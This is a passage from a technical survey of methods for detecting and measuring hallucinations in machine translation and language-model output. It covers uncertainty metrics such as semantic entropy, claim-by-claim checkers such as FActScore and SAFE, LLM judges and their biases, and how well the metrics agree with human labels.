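Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, tested translation models on subjects unlike their training data. As a hallucination detector, the model's probability score had an area under the curve of 37.7 on German legislation, which is worse than guessing, and 49.8 on English talks translated into Chinese. The models sometimes gave low probability to faithful translations with rare words and high probability to hallucinations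 made of common words. COMET-QE, which had performed badly in 2022, reached 82.4 and 89.4 on the same two sets.

Xu and colleagues also disagree with the idea behind ALTI+. In hallucinations that they provoked with misspellings and inserted words, the source contributed slightly more than in normal translations. The hallucinations stood out because the same few source words, often at the start of the sentence, kept their influence from one step to the next. A classifier trained to recognize this pattern, with fewer than 400 parameters, scored 91.4 on the legislation and 96.5 on the talks.

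That classifier was trained on induced hallucinations but also detected natural ones, so induced errors can be useful for training even if they are unreliable for ranking detectors. In a more realistic test, Xu and colleagues had 10,000 news sentences translated into Chinese. Of the 20 translations the classifier considered most suspicious, nine were hallucinations. When they also required a sentence-similarity detector to agree, and set stricter thresholds for both, nine translations were flagged, and eight of those were hallucinations.

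### Language models as detectors

Many users of a translation service can't see its probabilities or attention, but they can ask a large language model whether a translation contains something unrelated to the source. In *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages*, Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues (2024) tried eight language models on HalOmi. They chose the prompts using translations between German and English, then tested them on the other 16 directions. They scored the models' yes-or-no decisions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and about 0 for random ones.

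In high-resource languages, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.63, compared with 0.46 for BLASER-QE. In low-resource languages, Claude Sonnet, the best of the eight, scored about the same as BLASER-QE. For translations from Yoruba into Spanish, BLASER-QE and six of the new methods did little better than guessing. In some translation directions, hallucinations are so rare that a single decision can change a score noticeably. The English-Russian set, for example, has 148 translations and seven hallucinations.

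In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues tested four language models on factual recall, science and humanities, and found much lower accuracy in low-resource languages than in English. The models date from 2024, and newer ones probably do better, but they may still be weaker in the languages they have learned least well.

Translation detectors now also need to find the small additions that language models make. In April 2026, Vasileva and Sim reported that LaBSE could not reliably detect these, because an extra phrase on the same topic has little effect on the meaning of the whole sentence. Their word-linking detector, CheckAlign, replaces the attention methods, which need weights that are not available once a translation is finished. They also made 695 translations that open with a remark such as "Sure! Here is a possible translation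 in Italian". CheckAlign caught all of them, while their quality estimator caught 22%.

### SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

When a chatbot writes from memory, there is no source text whose use can be measured, so metrics can rely only on the model's uncertainty. Word probabilities are a poor measure of it, because a model that consistently gives the same fact may still divide its probability among several ways of stating it. Sampling several answers and comparing their meanings avoids this problem.

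SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, does this for longer texts. The model writes a passage, and then writes $N$ more in response to the same prompt, with some randomness in its choice of words. In one version, an entailment model estimates the probability that each extra passage $s_n$ contradicts a given sentence $r$ of the original, and the score is the average:

$$S(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradiction} \mid s_n, r)$$

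Suppose a model writes a biography saying that Ada Cole grew up in Leeds, and three more biographies from the same model contradict this with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. The sentence's score is the average, 0.6, which suggests that the model guessed the city. The method needs only the generated text, so it works on a commercial chatbot whose output probabilities are hidden.

*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, gives one number for the model's uncertainty about a question. It takes three steps:

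1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, so that "Leeds" and "She grew up in Leeds" count as one answer.
3. Estimate the probability $p(c)$ of each group $c$ and calculate the entropy:

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

The probabilities can come from the model or, more simply, from counting answers. Here are three possible sets of five answers to the question of where Ada Cole grew up, with the probabilities estimated by counting:

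| Five sampled answers | Group sizes | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds; In Leeds; It was Leeds; The city of Leeds; She grew up in Leeds | 5 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Leeds; In Leeds; It was Leeds; Hull; York | 3, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 0.95 |
| Leeds; Hull; York; Bath; Derby | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

The calculation for the second row is $-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2) = 0.95$. No two answers match word for word, so the entropy of the wordings is the same in every row and cannot show whether the model is guessing the city.

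Sampling takes more computation than using log-probability, since each check needs several answers and an entailment model to compare them. The entailment model can also make mistakes, and five answers give only a rough estimate of the entropy. A model that answers "Leeds" 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of doing so five times in a row ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), which would give an estimated entropy of zero.

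### Falsehoods that a model repeats

If Ada Cole in fact grew up in Hull, the first row of the table describes a false answer with a semantic entropy of zero. Every method based on uncertainty has this limit because it measures whether the model would give the same answer again. A model that has learned a falsehood well gives the same false answer each time, so taking 20 samples instead of five would not help.

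How well these metrics detect an error therefore depends on the kind of error. A model that guesses a birthday will probably vary its answer, but it will tend to repeat a common misconception, like those in TruthfulQA, with high probability.

Research on translation offers some evidence for the distinction. When Guerreiro and colleagues had their model retranslate sentences, fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to replace with a correct translation. Only 4 of the 44 different hallucinated sentences were exact copies of training references, but the others contained long passages that appeared often in the training data. The model had learned these phrases, so random changes to the network were less likely to remove them from the output.

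Semantic entropy can also be high when all of a model's answers are correct. A model asked five times to name a city in England might give five different correct answers and get 1.61, the maximum score for five answers. The metric therefore suits questions with one right answer. For longer texts, someone must first decide which statements to check.

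## Checking text claim by claim, and language models as judges

Measuring uncertainty cannot expose a falsehood that a model repeats every time, but outside evidence can. A biography may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, so one verdict on the whole text would be of little use. Claim-based metrics check the statements separately, usually in five steps:

1. Split the text into *claims*, short statements that each contain one piece of information.
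2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
3. Search for evidence in an encyclopedia or on the web.
4. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. Combine the decisions into a score.

A language model usually does the splitting, rewriting and deciding, though a small trained classifier such as MiniCheck can also make the decisions.

### FActScore and F1 at K

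Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, defined the score of a text $y$ as the share of its claims $A_y$ that a chosen knowledge source $C$ supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

A model's FActScore is the share of claims in a response that the source supports, averaged over the prompts the model answers. Min and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia. They scored claims instead of sentences because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

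Freelancers checked generated biographies of 183 people claim by claim. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Each biography cost about $4 to check, so the researchers also automated the process. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's claims from memory, it put the score at 82.1%, almost double the human figure. When it was given passages from Wikipedia, it put the score at 47.6%.

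FActScore takes no account of what a text leaves out or of how often a model declines to answer. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024, uses Google Search as its source and adds a measure of recall. Nobody can list everything a biography should contain, so the evaluator chooses a number $K$ of supported claims that counts as complete. If $S$ of a text's $n$ claims have support, the formulas, which *FactCorrector* (2026) also uses, are

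$$P = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

and the score is 0 if no claim has support. Take a biography with 18 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones. Its FActScore is 18/20, or 0.90. With $K = 64$, its recall is 18/64, or 0.28, and its F1 at 64 is 0.43. The table compares it with three other invented texts:

| Text | Supported | Unsupported | FActScore | Recall at 64 | F1 at 64 |
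|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example biography | 18 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Two safe statements | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| A long biography | 60 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| The example plus 20 obvious facts | 38 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

A model can get a perfect FActScore by writing two safe statements. F1 at K penalizes such short texts, but it rewards padding, because an obvious fact counts as much as an informative one. *Core* (2024) warns that a model could raise its factual precision by stating obvious facts or repeating the claims most likely to be true.

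Length also affects precision in ordinary use. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. To test whether early errors caused later ones, they put a false detail in the first sentence and had the model continue. The precision of the remaining sentences hardly changed (91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original first sentence). They concluded that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then adds less reliable details.

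The choice of $K$ can change the score greatly. With $K = 20$, the example biography would get 0.90 instead of 0.43. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets $K$ to the median number of claims per response across all the tested models for a given kind of task, so adding several wordy models to a comparison can lower the scores of the others.

Recall at K also counts claims regardless of their importance. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the succession but not how she regained it. Adding twenty more true facts about her childhood would improve its F1 at K, even if the biography still didn't explain how she regained her place.

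### Cutting the text and keeping the context

A text's score depends on how finely the metric splits it into claims. SAFE's splitter produced four overlapping claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the evidence supports only the first two, the text scores 0.5, but it would score 0 if the splitter had kept everything in one claim. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that FActScore changes with the splitting method, and that a method can produce higher scores without producing better claims. It recommends discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support.

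Some sentences contain no claims to check. Song, Kim and Iyyer found that SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number" as claims. Their metric, VeriScore, extracts only claims about events and states that evidence could confirm or refute, and ignores advice, opinions and fiction. It extracted 0.03 claims per sentence from GPT-4's short stories and 2.31 from its continuations of non-fiction books.

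Three raters preferred VeriScore's list of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments. The test favoured VeriScore because the raters had to pick the list with the most verifiable content, and because the researchers left out SAFE's relevance filter to save time and money. However, the researchers report that this filter sometimes removes claims worth checking.

Other statements lose their meaning when split into smaller claims. One example is the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements. Checking that Johnson was impeached, and that the impeachment concerned misconduct, would not test whether it set that precedent.

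Recent splitters rarely misstate the text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misrepresented the original and 13 that needed more context. In a similar check for *VetScore* (2026), a metric for veterinary answers, 11 of 120 segments had problems, and correcting them barely changed the scores. Neither check shows whether a different but equally accurate split would change the score. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the evidence on splitting as mixed, because splitting can improve accuracy but also adds noise.

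A claim can also be impossible to check because it has lost its context. For example, a reader can't check "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without knowing which film it refers to. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) counts a claim as self-contained if a reader can understand it without the surrounding text and it still means what it meant in that text.

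Adding context to a claim can also introduce errors. Suppose a biography says that Ada Cole won a prize in 1975, and the claim is rewritten as "Ada Cole, the drummer of Redwing, won a prize in 1975". If Cole actually played in another band, the rewritten claim fails even though she did win the prize. *Molecular Facts* (2024) found that 1.7% of claims contained unnecessary facts after SAFE's rewriting, compared with 9.6% after a simpler method.

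### Missing and misleading evidence

A metric can count a true claim as an error if the source it uses lacks the information to support the claim. FActScore checks a biography against its subject's Wikipedia page. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's page does not name the director, so FActScore counts the claim as an error, although the film's page confirms it.

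Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on 786 biographical facts. Three annotators, who could search the whole web, judged the facts, and the researchers compared each metric with the majority verdict. Their own method, BAFE, searches the web only for claims that Wikipedia does not support.

| Metric | Evidence | Agreement with people | Cost per text | Minutes per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
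| SAFE | Five web searches per claim | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one web search | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates, and it uses short extracts from search results, which can omit the relevant passage. Fan and colleagues found that SAFE matched their annotators on 81.8% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, about six points less than their own judge did. *EAVer* (2026) reduces repeated searching by grouping related claims and storing evidence for reuse.

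An unsupported claim is not necessarily false. Song, Kim and Iyyer had people judge 320 claims using search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and were inconclusive for 135. The VeriScore metric would count the last two groups as unsupported, though the search results contradicted only 6% of those claims. The inconclusive claims may include true statements that are hard to confirm by searching, as well as fabrications that nobody has written about.

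Political claims are harder still, because professional fact-checkers use intermediate ratings as well as true and false. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a test of 15 language models on more than 6,000 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models struggled to reliably predict which of six ratings the site had given each claim.

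### True claims that mislead together

Checking claims separately misses falsehoods that arise from how a text combines true claims. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of true statements rearranged to imply a false chain of events. Suppose Cole left the band Redwing in May and the band won a prize in June. A biography that says "Redwing won a prize. Cole left the band" suggests that she left after the win, but both claims are true and pass the check. The paper also proposes a metric that checks the order of events as well as the claims.

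A text can also mix up people with the same name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) examines paragraphs that present true facts about different people as if they were all about one person. FActScore can give such a paragraph a perfect score, even though no real person fits the description.

An accurate claim may still lead readers to infer something false, even if it follows logically from the evidence. *SoK* treats this as a limit on what formal checking can do.

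Most scores also give every claim equal weight, so a wrong drug dose counts the same as a wrong founding date. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes metrics that take importance into account. These would suit medical answers better than a simple average, but a person or a model has to decide which claims are important.

### Was SAFE better than people?

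SAFE's creators compared its verdicts with human labels for about 16,000 facts. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, the verdicts matched the labels 72% of the time. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. If that sample is representative, and both were right whenever they agreed, the human labels were wrong for about 21% of the facts and SAFE's verdicts for about 7%. SAFE was also about 20 times cheaper than human labeling. The researchers described this kind of performance as "superhuman".

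Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, replied that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, and likened the claim to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. Comparison with a professional fact-checker would be a harder test.

SAFE and the human annotators also checked facts against different sources. The human labels came from the FActScore biographies, which freelancers earning $15 to $25 an hour had checked against Wikipedia, as instructed, while SAFE could search the web. A freelancer who correctly marked a fact as unsupported because Wikipedia did not mention it would count as wrong if SAFE found it elsewhere.

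Two freelancers who checked the same biographies agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, so carelessness probably explains only part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues' annotators could use the whole web, and SAFE's labels matched theirs 84.5% of the time. The original comparison is good evidence that SAFE can correct labels that people assigned using only Wikipedia, but weak evidence that it outperforms people with the same access to information.

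Disagreements between an AI fact-checker and expert labels can also improve a benchmark. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, from the University of Washington, describes a procedure for research reports in which the fact-checker has to submit evidence when it disagrees with a label. Its answer does not automatically count as an error, because the label may be wrong.

### Asking a model to mark the errors

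A language model can also judge a whole text at once. The prompt contains the source, the output, a list of error categories and instructions for using them. The model returns the exact words that are wrong, a category for each error and usually a reason. This approach, called *span annotation*, automates the kind of marking that Thomson and Reiter had people do on basketball reports.

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, compared six models with people on three tasks. Two involved generated text:

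- **Data-to-text:** 1,200 weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports, which language models had written from newly downloaded data. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test marked errors in six categories, such as contradictory, not checkable and misleading.
- **Translation:** 2,854 translations from English into nine languages, in which professional translators had marked major and minor errors.

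The third task was to find propaganda techniques in news articles. The researchers scored each model by how much the words it marked and the categories it assigned overlapped with those of the human annotators.

The models' agreement with human annotators was moderate at best. On the data-to-text task, DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, had an F1 of 0.23, compared with 0.18 for Llama 3.3, the model of the same size on which it was based. But the annotators also disagreed with one another, and o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking mostly agreed with them at least as well as two annotators agreed with each other. Reasoning models generally did better, and o3-mini also beat GPT-4o. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which even without extended reasoning did about as well as o3-mini and was especially good at translation.

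Marking 1,000 data-to-text outputs cost about $500 with crowd workers, $10.50 with Claude and $3.60 with o3-mini. Removing the detailed instructions lowered Llama's F1 from 0.20 to 0.11 in a preliminary test. Asking Llama to reason step by step lowered it to 0.09, because the reasoning tended to lead the model to leave real errors unmarked.

Low agreement does not show who is wrong, so the researchers also checked 216 of the models' marks on the data-to-text and propaganda tasks without knowing which model had made them. They judged 49.5% of these marks fully correct, and 56.4% of those made by reasoning models. They also checked 108 human marks on the data-to-text task and judged 45.3% correct. The models' correct marks overlapped only 24% with the human marks, or 51% when categories were ignored, so the human annotators had missed much of what the models correctly found or had put it in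 another category.

The models' mistakes included flagging harmless rounding, choosing the wrong category and reporting that wind speeds were missing from data that contained them. Span annotation also has trouble with omissions, because omitted content leaves no words in the output to mark.

### Separating true additions from false ones

A judge may also need to decide whether an unsupported addition is true. Suppose an article mentions a hospital in Belfast without saying where the city is. A summary that calls Belfast "a city of the United Kingdom" and one that calls it "a city in America" are both unfaithful to the article, but only the second is false and would misinform a reader.

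In *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,336 summaries to test language models as judges. They started with correct summaries and left about a third unchanged. They added a description of a person, place or organization to each of the others, using either the correct description from Wikidata or one that belonged to something else. The judge had to decide which of the three kinds each summary was.

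They also tested a two-stage search. The judge first looked for support in the article, then used what was missing to search an outside knowledge base. These are F1 scores averaged over the three classes, multiplied by 100:

| Judge | Article and model's own knowledge | With two-stage search |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 31.9 | – |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 32.8 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 46.0 | 46.6 |
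| GPT-4o | 46.1 | 50.1 |

Llama did little better than chance without the search, and GPT-4o did no better than the much smaller Qwen model. The models had the most trouble with true additions. To classify one correctly, the judge has to know that it is true and also recognize that the article does not support it. Qi, Cao and colleagues attribute the errors to the models' own knowledge, which can make a familiar fact seem supported when the article never mentions it.

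These models date from 2024, and every addition was a short description attached to a name, so the scores are weak evidence about newer judges or subtler additions.

### Judges in 2026

In an August 2026 study, Song and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to mark errors in descriptions of data, and also had three people check 240 outputs from four systems. GPT-5.1's scores for the systems correlated with the human scores at more than 0.90. The annotators agreed strongly on incorrect facts (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.810) but much less on uncheckable and misleading statements, which limits how closely any judge can match them on those two categories.

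Translation results from October 2026 also show that agreement depends on the type of error. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared four models with professional annotators on English-German and Chinese-English translations. A mark counted as a match if it overlapped with a human one of the same kind. The table gives F1:

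| Error marked | Two people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Minor error | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The models came close to human agreement on mistranslations, but mostly fell well short on omissions and minor errors. At least 80% of the character positions they gave for errors did not match the words they had quoted, so the researchers searched for the quoted words instead. The best models of late 2026 may do better, since none of these four was a leading model and three used little or no extended reasoning.

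Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested a stronger model, gpt-6-sol, against five decision models. On 2,675 texts from RAGTruth, three of the six judges had almost the same balanced accuracy but made very different errors:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinated texts missed | Faithful texts flagged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
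| gpt-6-sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $10.97 |
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.09 |
| jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.22 |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies contain a hallucination. At these rates, gpt-6-sol would catch about 94 of them but also flag 259 faithful replies, while Perplexity Decider would catch about 68 and flag 29 faithful ones. gpt-6-sol would suit a hospital where someone reviews every flagged reply, and Perplexity Decider would suit a chatbot that blocks flagged replies automatically. Some of gpt-6-sol's apparent false alarms may be real errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed.

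gpt-6-sol had a clearer advantage on other types of error, leading the best decision model by about 4 points on texts that contradict themselves and by 8 on texts that break the user's instructions. The decision models' probabilities were also overconfident, though less so than those of the GPT-6 models, so a reported 95% certainty probably overstates the chance that the model is right.

### Bias towards a model's own output

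Language models used as judges have known biases. Their verdicts can depend on the order of two answers, and they may favour longer answers and tend to prefer their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), eight models each ranked all eight models' answers to medical questions. On average, a judge ranked its own model's answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight judges showed this bias, including those whose answers ranked among the worst. Neither the quality of the answer nor knowing which model wrote it explained the effect.

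A judge's preference for its own output may extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested with images and text. Among models based on Qwen, the judge favored the other model's output in nine of 12 judge-and-writer pairs. A judge from another company may therefore be safer than a different model from the same family.

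These studies measured preferences between answers, so they do not show how many factual errors a judge misses in text from its own model. A judge that relies only on its training is likely to miss an error if it learned the same falsehood as the model that wrote the text. Giving the judge outside evidence reduces that risk, as it did when ChatGPT checked biographies written by InstructGPT.

Short factual answers leave less room for preference. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro judged up to 200 answers to trivia questions, and all three gave the same verdict on 97.7% of them. In a separate check, GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels 99% of the time. One disagreement was over an answer containing "I don't know", which the model classed as a refusal and people marked as wrong.

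## How well the metrics agree with people and with each other

Most metrics do well in the paper that introduces them, but those papers use different datasets, human ratings and measures of correlation. Even the evidence on ROUGE is inconsistent. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) cites one study that found the version that counts single words to be the worst ROUGE variant and another, on different data, that found it to be the best. Testing several kinds of metric on the same outputs gives a fairer comparison.

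### Six kinds of metric on the same replies

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of metric on four datasets. Two came with labelled replies. People labelled the replies in BEGIN, while ChatGPT was asked to write the hallucinated replies in HaluEval. For the other two, TruthfulQA and FaithDial, 37 models wrote replies for the study. Nobody labelled these replies, so they can show only whether the metrics agree with each other.

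The table gives agreement with the labels. The first three columns of figures are the parts of BEGIN.

| Metric | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat | Wizard | HaluEval dialogue | HaluEval questions | Average | Average weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Combination of five metrics | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
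| Q² (questions and answers) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| FaithDial critic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Similarity to the passage (BERTScore) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Trained consistency scorer (UniEval) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, although the paper calls it GPT-4.

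The "Average" column mixes two kinds of score. GPT-4 and the critic give yes-or-no answers, so their figures are weighted F1, which calculates F1 separately for hallucinated and faithful replies and averages the two, weighted by class size. The other metrics return a number, so their figures are areas under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. The last column uses weighted F1 for all six metrics. GPT-4 is still first there and the consistency scorer still last, but Q² drops from third to fifth.

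Like accuracy, weighted F1 can be misleading when one label dominates. About 83% of the CMU-DoG replies are hallucinated, so a metric that flags every reply has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 0.91 for hallucinated replies and 0 for faithful ones, and the weighted average is

$$0.83 \times 0.91 + 0.17 \times 0 \approx 0.75$$

The consistency scorer got exactly this score on CMU-DoG, where it flagged 2,949 of 2,950 replies. The similarity metric and the combination also flagged nearly everything and got the same score. This is partly because Kulkarni and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each metric its highest weighted F1 on the same data. If a metric's scores contain little information and most replies are hallucinated, the best threshold is one that flags every reply.

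Metrics that flag everything appear to agree with each other. The consistency scorer and the similarity metric had more than 80% overlap in their correct decisions on two parts of BEGIN, but the correlations between most metrics' scores were weak. On BEGIN, the consistency scorer's results had a moderate negative correlation with GPT-4's.

The critic did well on BEGIN but no better than guessing on HaluEval. It failed on HaluEval's conversations as well as its question answering, flagging 8,686 of 10,000 conversational replies when only half were hallucinated. Its training data came from Wizard of Wikipedia, as did part of BEGIN. HaluEval's conversations and the errors ChatGPT was asked to produce were probably too different from that data.

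The choice of metric can determine a study's result. GPT-4's scores showed that model size affected hallucination on both TruthfulQA and FaithDial. The critic's scores showed no significant effect on FaithDial, and the similarity metric showed none on TruthfulQA. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their similarity scores but improved their scores from the critic and GPT-4.

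### Equal accuracy, different error rates

Two metrics can be about equally accurate and still flag different texts. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared five checkers on LLM-AggreFact, the collection of labelled claims and documents, which they divided into 14 datasets. MiniCheck-7B had a balanced accuracy of 77.4% and GPT-4 Turbo 76.2%. But on five of the datasets, these two checkers agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. A developer looking for errors to fix would therefore see different problems depending on which checker they used.

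The two checkers also disagree about how often a system hallucinates. If $h$ is the true share of unsupported claims, $s$ the share of those that a checker catches, and $f$ the share of supported claims it wrongly flags, the rate it reports is

$$q = hs + (1-h)f$$

Here are two invented checkers, both with a balanced accuracy of 75%:

| Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims flagged | Reported rate if 10% are unsupported | Reported rate if 50% are unsupported |
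|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 45% | 65% |
| B | 60% | 10% | 15% | 35% |

Checker A reports too many errors in both cases, while B reports too many in the first and too few in the second. Real checkers show the same pattern. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 points, while a small MiniCheck model with the same balanced accuracy overestimated it by 11.2. For whole summaries, which count as wrong if any claim is unsupported, the estimates were off by 18.3 and 21.2 points.

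If $s$ and $f$ are known, solving the equation for $h$ should correct the estimate:

$$h = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Godbole and Jia tested this correction on four sets of texts from RAGTruth, measuring $s$ and $f$ on one system's output and using them to correct the estimates for the others. It helped on one set and made the estimates worse on three. For descriptions of businesses, the average error rose from 15.4 to 26.9 points, probably because $s$ and $f$ differ between systems. Adjusting the checker's threshold until its estimate matched the human rate for one system worked better, reducing the average error to 6.0 points. Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy increased the error to 19.3 points.

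The metrics ranked systems more reliably than they estimated rates. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong on 26% of the pairs of systems and MiniCheck-7B on 20%, but neither reversed a difference that was significant in the human labels. They either missed a significant difference or showed one that the labels did not support.

### Copying and length as shortcuts

A metric can agree with people for the wrong reason. Summaries that copy long passages from the article are usually faithful, so a metric that rewards copying will correlate with human ratings even if it cannot detect errors. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) measured copying by *density*, the average length of the passages that a summary takes word for word from its article. The scores of FactCC, the classifier trained on artificial errors, correlated at 0.36 with human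 ratings and 0.59 with density. For DAE, another trained metric, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.76.

They then tested how often each metric picked the more faithful of two summarization systems. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Metric | All pairs of 16 systems | Pairs of faithful systems that paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
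| FactCC retrained with a newer network | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| Metric trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Over all pairs, the trained metrics did no better than density. They did worse than guessing among faithful systems that paraphrase. These systems copy similarly small amounts of text, and they are the ones developers most need to compare.

The last metric in the table has a second component that predicts density from the network's internal representation of the text. Training changes the representation to make that prediction fail, so the metric must rely on other information. The method improved the ranking of faithful systems, but 59.2% is still not much better than guessing.

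Metrics for dialogue had a similar weakness. On Wizard of Wikipedia replies, an entailment metric correlated more strongly with density (0.51) than with human labels (0.37). On TopicalChat, Durmus and colleagues combined a reply's length with how predictable its words were under a language model. This measure ignored the rest of the conversation, but it agreed with people's ratings of reply quality better than the trained metrics did.

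Newer checkers still miss many unsupported claims that reuse the source's wording. In summaries and long answers, the checkers Godbole and Jia tested caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared most of their word pairs with the source. They were also more likely to wrongly reject supported claims that used different words from the source. MiniCheck-7B rejected even more supported claims when it processed long documents in pieces.

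### Detectors tested against ROUGE labels

Researchers who develop uncertainty-based detectors need to know which answers are wrong, and having people label thousands of answers is expensive. Many use ROUGE-L instead, counting an answer as a hallucination if its score against a reference is below 0.3. This penalizes complete sentences. Suppose the question is where Ada Cole grew up and the reference is "Hull". The answer "Ada Cole grew up in Hull" has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, so its score is

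$$\frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times 1}{\tfrac{1}{6} + 1} = \frac{2}{7} \approx 0.29$$

The answer is correct, but the rule labels it a hallucination. With a one-word reference, any answer of six or more words fails.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures how much this rule distorts published results. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer questions from three datasets, and scored six detectors against two sets of labels, one from ROUGE and one from GPT-4o mini acting as judge. These are areas under the ROC curve for four of them, averaged over the datasets:

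| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge's labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (from average word probability) | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
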